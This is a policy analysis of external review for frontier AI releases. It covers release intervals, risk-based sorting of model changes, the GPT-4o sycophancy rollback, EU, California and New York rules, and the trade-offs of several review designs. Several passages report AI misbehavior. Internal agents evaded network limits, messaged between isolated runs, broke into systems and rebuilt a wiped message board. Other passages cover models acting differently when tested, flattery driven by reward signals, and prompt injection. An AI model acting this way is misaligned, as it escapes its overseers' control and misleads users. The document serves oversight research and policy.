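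Speed helps most with tests that someone has already thought of. Drug reviewers know from decades of experience where to look for harm, such as in the liver. Carpenter and Ezell note that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is biased toward dangers people have already imagined. Still, the objection is mostly right about using device data to predict how long an AI review must take. The 156-day row shows what would happen if AI reviews took as long as 510(k)s, and there is no strong reason to think they would.

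The similarity between successive models also weakens the comparison. Reviewers who had just examined Opus 5 wouldn't start from nothing on Opus 5.5. Little's law still applies when reviews differ in length, because it only needs the average review time. If one model in three got a full 28-day review and the other two got a 7-day check of what had changed, the average would be 14 days. At a 22-day release interval, 0.6 reviews would then be open on average, instead of 1.3.

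It is hard to know when evidence about an earlier AI model still applies to a new one. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators can pool evidence about a drug because every patient takes the same molecule. An AI model's behavior, however, can change with further training or with changes to the software around it. In some tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, which reviewers relying on those models' results would have missed. Shared evidence can shorten a review, but someone still has to test whether the new model behaves like the old one.

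### Objections to the release intervals

Developers choose when to release models, so an interval of 22 days could change. Part of the recent shortening came from a decision to ship improvements in smaller pieces. The ratios show how many reviews would be open if developers changed nothing, but companies newly subject to a review rule would probably adjust. The ratios therefore can't show that outside review is impossible. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe building faster than anyone can check as a choice, not an inevitable result of the limits of science.

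A rule covering every developer would probably lengthen release intervals more than any one company's voluntary efforts, because no developer would lose customers to faster rivals by complying.

Approval rules have changed how companies in other industries behave. Aircraft makers, for example, group design changes into blocks partly because each round of testing is expensive. AI developers haven't had to adapt to approval in this way, a difference that matters when comparing aircraft review times with AI release intervals.

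Grouping models into fewer launches could reduce the number of releases per review. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as the first two models in one family. If it had launched them together with Haiku 5.5 on October 7, it would have had four launches from July to November instead of six, with a mean interval of 36 days. The number of releases per review would then fall from 1.3 to 0.8 for a 28-day review, and from 7.1 to 4.3 for a 156-day review. Customers would have waited 15 more days for Opus 5.5.

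The figures at today's intervals are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, but only if developers respond by grouping improvements into fewer releases. They could instead ship improvements as updates to existing models, which a rule that covered only launches would miss. Carpenter and Ezell see the definition of a "new" model as one of the main obstacles to FDA-style approval for AI. That definition could greatly change the number of releases counted. From late April to late October 2026, OpenAI's mean interval was 37 days for new models alone, but 17 days when changes to text models already in use were included. The 37-day mean is longer than the 26 days since July because it includes the wait for GPT-5.6.

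## Deciding which AI changes would go without prior review

OpenAI's release count between late April and late October 2026 more than doubles if it includes changes to models already in use. No outside reviewer could spend four weeks on each release, and regulators of devices, drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants don't try to review every change that way. Those industries sort changes by how much harm each could do. The company usually does the sorting, and the regulator checks some of it afterward. An AI regulator would also need a sorting procedure, and it could take most of one from the tests those industries already use.

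### Four questions about a change

| Question | Precedent | AI change that gets a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it add a dangerous capability? | A nuclear plant needs an amendment if a change makes a different type of accident possible | A new model that is much better at breaking into computers |
| Does it weaken a safeguard? | A drug maker needs prior approval to soften a warning | Narrowing the filters that block requests about weapons |
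| Does it widen access or tools? | A device maker needs a new 510(k) if a change substantially alters the intended use | Letting a chat model operate a user's computer |
| Does it invalidate earlier test results? | An aircraft change is automatically significant if it invalidates assumptions behind the original approval | Further training, which produces a model nobody has tested |

The question about access and tools would have flagged the late change to the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which gained a wider operating range after reviewers had classed it as unimportant. The question matters even more in AI, because a model's abilities depend partly on what surrounds it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists prompting and tool integrations among the things that determine what a frontier system can do. A model that was harmless in a chat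 window may be harmful with a browser and a password, even if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same.

The answers must then determine which of the three treatments a change receives. Two versions of the rule differ in which answers are serious enough to require prior approval and in who gets the benefit of the doubt.

| Answer | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on capability or safeguards | Prior approval | Prior approval |
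| Yes only on access, tools or earlier test results | Prior approval | Notify and proceed |
| Unclear | Notify and proceed | Record-only |
| No to all four | Record-only | Record-only |

Both rules need two additions from the older industries. A developer should be able to return immediately to an earlier, reviewed version, as airlines did with the Airbus A320 software. Each new version should also be compared with the last version a reviewer examined, because comparing it with the last one shipped could let a developer make a large change in many small steps.

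### A year of OpenAI's changes

The model release notes that OpenAI publishes have 25 entries from August 5, 2025 to August 18, 2026, a little over a year. Under the two rules they sort like this:

| Entries | Number | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New top models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in one entry | 1 | Prior approval | Prior approval |
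| Specialized or smaller models: GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 3 | Prior approval | Notify and proceed |
| GPT-5-Codex opened to outside software through the API | 1 | Prior approval | Notify and proceed |
| Updates to the everyday Instant models | 5 | Prior approval | Notify and proceed |
| Personality prompt, January 2026 | 1 | Notify and proceed | Record-only |
| Thinking-time settings, January and February 2026 | 1 | Notify and proceed | Record-only |
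| Revisions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended model behavior | 4 | Record-only | Record-only |
| Retirements of old models | 4 | Record-only | Record-only |

Under the strict rule, 15 entries need prior approval, 2 fall under notify and proceed, and 8 go in the developer's own files. Under the lenient rule, the counts are 6, 9 and 10.

Some of these placements are debatable. Anyone can download the open-weight models, train away their refusals and keep using them whatever OpenAI decides later. That counts as a weakened safeguard, so these models need prior approval even under the lenient rule.

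The update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI described it as reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A caveat in an answer about medicine or money serves much the same purpose as a warning on a drug label, which a drug company can't soften without approval. OpenAI may well be right that the caveats were unnecessary, but that is the developer's own judgment. If a regulator doubted it and required prior approval, the count under the lenient rule would rise from 6 to 7.

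The update of October 3, 2025 went in the opposite direction. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to recognize users in distress and respond better to them. Drug law would let a company strengthen a warning immediately, but the strict rule would hold this update back because retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to touch. During a 28-day review, people in distress would have kept using the weaker version unless OpenAI continued sending their conversations to its slower reasoning models. Of the updates listed, this one shows the strict rule's drawback most clearly.

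The thinking-time entry covers the January 10 cuts (one of them accidental), another small cut to the Standard setting on February 3, and the repair of the accidental cut on February 4. It is unclear whether shorter reasoning affects safety. In 2025 OpenAI sent sensitive conversations to reasoning models because those models handled them better, which suggests that a cut could matter, but a small one might have no effect. Under the strict rule, that doubt is enough to require a notice.

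At these counts, the strict rule would require a prior approval every 25 days on average, and the lenient rule would require one every 63 days. If each review took 28 days, an average of 1.1 reviews would be open at a time under the strict rule and 0.4 under the lenient one.

### What OpenAI's notes leave out

These counts are too low, because the model notes are incomplete. The separate ChatGPT release notes from OpenAI have at least eight more entries for text models in the same period:

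- GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in November and December 2025;
- GPT-5.5 Instant, in May 2026;
- two small models that take over when users reach their limits, in April and July 2026;
- updates to GPT-5.5 Instant on June 24 and to GPT-5.6 on August 6.

Neither log has an entry for the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Adding all nine brings the total under the strict rule to 24 prior approvals, or one every 16 days. Under the lenient rule, the total rises from 6 to 10, or one every 38 days, if GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 all count as new top models.

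The model notes also don't cover new tools. On May 29, 2026, OpenAI let Codex, its coding agent, see, click and type in applications on Windows computers. On June 8, it let ChatGPT send email from within a conversation. On July 9, it released ChatGPT Work, an agent that handles long tasks across a user's connected apps and files. All three get a yes on access and tools, so the strict rule would require prior approval for each, and the lenient rule would require a notice. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a developer's public notes to learn about changes and would need its own filing requirement, covering products as well as models.

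### The entries a regulator would skip

Under the strict rule, 10 of the 25 entries go ahead without prior review: the personality prompt, the thinking-time settings, the four Model Spec revisions and the four retirements. The lenient rule adds the five Instant updates, the three specialized or smaller models and the opening of GPT-5-Codex to outside software, for a total of 19.

Exempting model retirements from prior review looks safe. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, which would already have had whatever review the rules required.

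A Model Spec revision doesn't change any model on the day OpenAI publishes it, but it can signal a later change that does. The revision of October 27, 2025 clarified that a model may in some cases treat tool output as having implicit authority. That could matter for security, because attackers hide instructions in web pages and files that models read. Reviewers should examine the revision when OpenAI trains a model to follow it, and OpenAI's records should make it easy to link the training change to the revision.

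The personality prompt is the entry that most needs reconsidering. The lenient rule requires no notice of it, even though the problem with OpenAI's best-known bad update, nine months earlier, was a change in tone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy.

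OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

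The update passed, or at least got through, every check OpenAI ran before launch:

- Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. They also covered questions on topics such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
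- Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the good numbers, and it launched. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring and users' complaints had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

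OpenAI's release note for the update mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". A regulator who classified the update from that description would find no dangerous capability, weaker safeguard or new access. The regulator would answer yes only to the question about earlier test results, because OpenAI had retrained the model. The strict rule would therefore have required prior approval, while the lenient rule would have required a notice.

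The update weakened a safeguard, the reward signal that discouraged flattery, but OpenAI didn't know this at the time it would have filled in the form. San Onofre's owner was in the same position when it judged that its new steam generators needed no license amendment, because its answers could only be as accurate as its predictions.

Prior approval might not have stopped the update. An outside reviewer who reran OpenAI's tests would have got the same reassuring results. A reviewer who tested for sycophancy, or who took the experts' unease more seriously than a company with a launch planned, might have caught the problem. OpenAI's checks failed partly because it was nobody's job to look for problems the tests didn't cover. That strengthens the case for outside review, though the reviewer would still have to think of looking for them.

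OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI withdrew another update, to its o4-mini model, in early June 2025, but its model notes from August 2025 to August 2026 list no further withdrawals for bad behavior. That is mildly encouraging, though OpenAI decides what goes into the notes.

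### The o4-mini snapshot and the thinking-time error

OpenAI rolled back the o4-mini snapshot (a fixed version of the model) on June 6, 2025, after a rise in content flags. It didn't publish what kind of content triggered the flags or how large the increase was. This change would be classified the same way as the GPT-4o one, because although a change to response length sounds trivial, a new snapshot puts the earlier test results in doubt.

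An outside review might have been more likely to catch a problem with o4-mini than with GPT-4o. If the new snapshot produced more forbidden content in ordinary use, running a standard set of risky prompts on both versions might have revealed the difference. But the flags came from live traffic, which test prompts don't always resemble.

| Update that went wrong | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Time before OpenAI reversed it |
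|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Prior approval | Notify and proceed | 4 days |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Prior approval | Notify and proceed | Less than a week |
| Extended thinking time, January 2026 | No filing | No filing | 25 days |

The accidental cut to Extended thinking time lasted longest, and no sorting rule could have caught it because OpenAI didn't know it had made the change. A developer could catch this kind of mistake by regularly comparing the settings in use with the settings it has approved. The same check would help a regulator more than a longer form would.

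On this evidence, the lenient rule would have let all three mistakes reach the public, while the strict rule would have given a reviewer the chance to stop two. But monitoring exposed the problems with the two model updates within days, and OpenAI could reverse them within about a day. A 28-day review of all five Instant updates in the worked year would have delayed each one by several times as long as the bad updates were in use. For changes to tone and format on a model that the developer hosts, notice, close monitoring and fast rollback seem better than prior review.

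There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, both updates are known because monitoring caught them, so they can't show how often monitoring fails. A change that made a model slightly more useful to someone building a weapon would produce few complaints and perhaps no flags. Second, a rollback works only if the developer still controls the model. OpenAI couldn't have recalled the gpt-oss models from people who had already downloaded them, so prior approval is a reviewer's only chance to prevent harm from those models.

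### What the law requires after a modification

The three main sets of rules for frontier models require developers to report some changes but don't make them wait for approval of any. Each set defines a reportable modification differently.

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) file a Model Report with the EU's AI Office, explaining why they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. The Code treats evaluation as part of a model's whole lifecycle, and signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include greater capability from further training, extra tools or more computing power for each answer, as well as serious incidents and better test methods. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the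 update and a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a cycle with lighter evaluations at trigger points during development and full assessments before launch and before each report update.

These triggers closely match the questions about capability, tools and earlier test results. They would cover an increase in thinking time large enough to make a model materially more capable, but not the January 2026 cuts. Developers that don't sign the Code may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to request information, demand access or order recalls since August 2, 2026.

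California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is triggered when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Large developers interpret that phrase in their own frameworks. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly raise the threshold for what counts as a substantial modification.

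This law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A model just under the threshold can therefore cross it through updates alone.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation, so giving a model to an outside testing organization doesn't require a report. A limited preview such as the one for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 probably does, if the selected customers were using the model rather than evaluating it. The report would then have been due 13 days before the general release.

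**New York's RAISE Act** was not yet in force in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the heavily amended version she signed on March 27, 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amended law as closely tracking California's in many respects, so a New York report for a modified model will probably depend on the same kind of trigger.

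New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to define a substantial modification, which California leaves to developers. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

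An update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would probably not require a report under California's law. The required risk assessments cover catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Neither flattery nor a rise in content flags comes close to that. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report the update only if it concluded that flattery had changed one of the systemic risks in its report, which is possible but hard to justify.

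### Models that stay inside the company

Every count in this section starts from a public log, which doesn't list models that only the developer's own staff and software use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls such use internal deployment. The paper notes that the most advanced systems always exist inside a company first, and expects that a growing number will stay there, possibly for as long as they are used. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains an advantage over competitors, and releasing the model would give part of that advantage away.

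Keeping a model inside the company prevents outside criminals from using it, but the model may run with fewer safeguards and more permissions than a public version while doing work that shapes the next model. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successor, and about a company accumulating great power without anyone outside noticing. Their argument is partly a forecast, and they acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use models internally. The unauthorized network traffic that OpenAI found in May 2026 came from agents it was still training and testing, so problems have already occurred before release.

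A trigger tied to release misses all of this. Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1, starts using it on its own code the next day and releases it on June 1. The developer would file a release-based report only after three months of use, and would never file one if it never released the model. Under the four questions, the answer on capability would have been yes on March 1.

Whether a law covers internal use of a model depends on how it defines "deploy." Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them the term could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. California's law, which passed after their paper appeared, defines the term more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, which excludes use by the developer's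 own staff.

California covers internal use differently. A large developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that a model circumvents oversight there. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Scheduled reports cover models that release-based reports would miss, but they can come late. On a three-month schedule, a company that starts using a model the day after it sends a summary could use it for almost three months before the state is told. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public wouldn't be told even then.

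Other industries trigger review earlier. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype, years before an airline buys one. The AI equivalent would be to ask the four questions when anyone, including the developer's own employees and agents, first uses a model. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a voluntary step in that direction, though it applies to only one kind of internal use.

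## Choosing an external review that fits the release interval

Sorting changes by risk determines which ones have to wait for an outside reviewer. A regulator still has to decide what the reviewer does, how long the review takes, and what happens if the reviewer objects or runs late. The regulator can choose among five main designs, which take up the reviewers' and the developer's time at different points.

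### A fixed window before every major release

Reviewers get each new model about 28 days before launch under the EU code, or up to 30 days before launch under the US framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each been launching models 20 to 26 days apart, so reviews of one company's models would often overlap.

The main strength of this design is that nobody has to judge in advance which launches matter, because a model its developer considers routine gets the same tests as a flagship. Reviewers can run existing tests for hacking or biological knowledge and try known ways around the safeguards, and the developer knows the date they will finish.

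Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three things that tests of a finished model can miss. The company may already have used the model internally for a long time. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Extra days before launch would help with the last problem but not much with the other two. A review window tied to launches also misses every update between them.

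A fixed-length external review fails when the reviewers run out of time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period that Congress would set. If CAISI didn't finish because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could launch without penalty. In an annotated edition of the proposal with the same title, Khan (2026) objects that this would weaken the mandate most when the agency is busy, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

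Drug law supports Khan's position. A company making a moderate manufacturing change may ship after 30 days if the FDA does not respond, but a company making a major change must wait for approval. Automatic permission is reasonable for a small model update and much harder to defend for a model with new hacking abilities. The opposite fault is a review that ends only because its deadline has arrived, which is one interpretation of the FDA's approvals just before its deadlines.

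### Full review of selected releases, with notices for the rest

Reviewers can instead spend longer on fewer models by reviewing only each developer's new most capable model. In 2026, Anthropic has launched one every 55 days on average, and OpenAI every 69 days. At either pace, a 28-day review ends well before the next review starts, so the same team can follow one developer from model to model. For its other models, the developer files a notice and launches at once or after a short wait.

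OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require a new public safety report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or when it launches with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model had. Charnock and colleagues would also vary what the reviewers can see. For a significant jump in capability, they suggest access to some of the model's internal signals and permission to train it further, and for a step change, or when the decision to launch depends on the results, full access to its internals.

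The extra time lets reviewers build tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that went wrong. Models below the threshold, however, get almost no outside attention. Opus 5, which Anthropic described as coming close to Fable 5, would have needed just a notice under a rule that selects only new top models for longer review.

Developers write the notices, so the design depends on them describing their changes accurately, and OpenAI's note for the GPT-4o update gave no indication of the flattery. A regulator can guard against such omissions by checking a random sample of notices, as NRC inspectors do with the changes that nuclear plants make under 10 CFR 50.59.

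### Advance approval of a range of changes

Reviewers can approve a type of change once and let the developer make it repeatedly, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The developer waits for the first review but can then make changes within the approved range without waiting for another.

Updates to a chat model's everyday version are the natural candidates. An agreement might let OpenAI retrain its Instant model for tone, length and helpfulness on these conditions:

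- the new version refuses at least as many requests on a fixed set of dangerous prompts as the last version reviewers examined;
- it scores no worse on a test of flattery;
- it gets no new tools;
- OpenAI releases it to a small share of users first and can restore the old version within a day.

OpenAI's model notes list five Instant updates in the year to August 2026. Reviewing each one separately for 28 days would have taken 140 days of a team's time. If the team had instead spent 45 days agreeing on conditions for a pre-approved range of updates, it would have saved 95 days, and users would have had each update about four weeks sooner than with separate reviews.

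Every update inside the range has to pass the tests, including the small ones that a selective review would skip. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to measure. An agreement written in early 2025 would probably have had no test for flattery, because OpenAI's own launch checks had none, and the GPT-4o update would have passed. A general-purpose model can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from cases where nobody can assign odds.

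The approval conditions also become less reliable over time, because a developer that trains against the same prompts for a year may raise its scores without improving the model's behavior. Reviewers would need to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. A new pre-training run should end the approval, since evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

### Standing access during development

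Evaluators can also work inside the company while it trains and uses its models. This adds no waiting time at launch if the evaluators have kept up, but it takes months to arrange and requires a team to work on it continuously.

Giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access is the newest of the five designs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. The team has six people, who use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

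OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, under which six evaluators will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. The evaluators will examine training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

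The best argument for standing access is the episode at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Evaluators inside the company might have caught it, though OpenAI's engineers took about two months to recognize the problem.

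Apollo's six evaluators are studying one kind of risk over four months. At its recent pace, OpenAI would launch four or five models in that time. The evaluators' work doesn't replace testing each model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

Standing access can also fail while appearing to work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR says it has staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies and works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that any authority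 it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

Gyges wrote a month before the METR team started work, and the first results support part of the criticism. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic defended its heavy redactions as a way to keep useful information from other developers. But METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know how much they can't check. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the limits on its work.

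The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues list three features of bank supervision that Anthropic's plan lacks. A bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and at the highest level it can freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them authority to halt a short, published list of actions, such as the release of a model above a stated capability level.

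### Periodic or after-release review, with power to withdraw

Developers can also launch without waiting for a review and have reviewers look back at fixed intervals. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider reviews at irregular times, at regular intervals or after particular events, and suggest one every 12 months for all but the least ambitious companies. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and that an independent evaluator publish a review of it. If a developer launches every 22 days, six months covers about eight launches and a year covers about 17.

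Retrospective reviewers can use evidence that isn't available before a launch, such as complaints, incidents and logs. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found four cases in which Claude models had got into real organizations' live systems. A periodic review can also cover the whole company, including models that are never released to the public.

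The review that Homewood and colleagues describe checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, but a company can fully comply with a weak one. Charnock and colleagues note that caps on the number of requests may also stop reviewers who have only the public version of a model from running enough attempts. Most importantly, harm may occur before the review. With a six-month cycle, a dangerous model could be on sale for almost half a year before a scheduled review began.

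The power to withdraw a model can fail if it is used too hastily. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), reports that the directive that took Fable 5 off the market was triggered by a jailbreak that another company had found and reported to officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. A regulator can also fail by not using its strongest power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

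A withdrawal order also has little effect on a model that anyone has been able to download. If the developer has already released a successor, the order would have to cover any newer model with the same flaw.

### How many teams the work needs

A team that takes 28 days per review, with no gaps, completes 13 a year (365 ÷ 28). At their release intervals since July 2026, Anthropic would launch about 17 models a year, OpenAI 14 and Google 18, or 49 in total. Two more developers at the average pace of those three would bring the total to about 82. For a rule that selects only new top models, six a year per developer is a fair assumption, since the intervals between such models work out to 6.6 a year for Anthropic and 5.3 for OpenAI.

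| What reviewers examine | Developers | Reviews a year | Teams, 28 days each | Teams, 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new model | 3 | 49 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| Every new model | 5 | 82 | 6.3 | 20.2 |
| New top models only | 3 | 18 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| New top models only | 5 | 30 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

A team can complete only four 90-day reviews a year, so the regulator needs about three times as many teams as it would for 28-day reviews. Reviewing only top models reduces the number of teams needed by almost the same factor. A regulator could therefore review each top model for 90 days with little more staff than it would need to review every model for 28 days.

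The table's figures are minimums because they are based on evenly spaced launches. If a 28-day review had started on the day of each of the 19 launches from July 9 to November 18, six reviews would have been open at the end of September and six on November 18. With four teams taking the models in order, ten of the 19 would have waited for a free team, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon waiting longest, at 19 days.

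Teams also need time to build new tests, train staff and take holidays. If this work and leave take up a quarter of the year, a team completes about ten reviews instead of 13, and reviewing three developers' models takes five teams.

Standing access takes at least one team per developer, or three to five in total, and that number doesn't rise when developers release more often. But one team can't examine every model thoroughly. At Anthropic's release interval, spending 28 days on each model would take 1.3 teams.

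CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Suppose a team of ten costs $5 million a year, including pay, computing and secure offices. If CAISI did nothing else, its current budget would pay for three teams. A budget of $100 million would pay for 20, almost enough for 90-day reviews of every model from five developers. Khan expects people to be scarcer than computers, since running a model for tests costs far less than training one, and the experts a reviewer needs can earn more in industry.

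Khan also doubts that the country needs a market of private reviewers. Other industries license private assessors when the government has too many assessments to do itself, and there are only about five frontier developers. However, those five may require 82 reviews a year, and Khan accepts that growth in model versions and internal uses could justify a mix of government and private reviewers.

### Who could stop a release

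Sexton argues for mandatory vetting because the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and because developers can leave a voluntary system. Sexton wants an independent review of whether each new frontier model is safe to release before it launches, and a ban if it is not. Any decision to block a model should be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

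Sexton sees problems with letting either CAISI or private auditors decide whether to block a model's launch. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so a White House could use that power for reasons other than safety. Private auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit and would find it harder to see classified information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a private auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

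*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, by Castro, presents the opposing view of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Castro compares AI models to software and publishing, where American law generally punishes harm afterward instead of requiring permission first. Castro argues that a licensing system would let politics into technical decisions and burden American companies while foreign ones kept releasing models that anyone could download. Castro would rather fix the insecure software that hackers already exploit and give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

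Castro also cites the five to nine years the FAA takes to review a new aircraft. That figure covers new designs, so it is the wrong comparison for most AI releases. Castro's warning about politics has held up better, since the government later forced Fable 5 off the market.

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed and undesirable for AI but concludes from the same episode that the present arrangement is worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, and a system created by Congress would give companies published reasons and a way to appeal. Anthropic got neither, and Londoño says the government acted on verbal evidence with no expert report. Londoño wants Congress to write a narrow law that covers only significant risks.

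Third Way and Cato agree that the government already has a veto in practice and should have to follow rules when using it. They disagree about whether those rules should require permission before launch. Castro's preference for acting afterward is reasonable when the developer can reverse the harm by restoring an old version. The case for it is weak when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a penalty after the attack would come too late.

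Carpenter and Ezell explain why copying the FDA would be difficult even for people who want the government to decide first. Besides deep uncertainty and the trouble of defining the product, they identify two poor fits:

- **Risks that spread.** A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, so a trial on patients can measure the harm. An AI model can harm people who never use it, for instance when a criminal uses it to attack a hospital.
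- **Many hands.** One company may train a model, another connect it to tools and a third put it in front of customers. A drug application has one company to answer for the product.

They don't reject approval altogether. They think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these difficulties.

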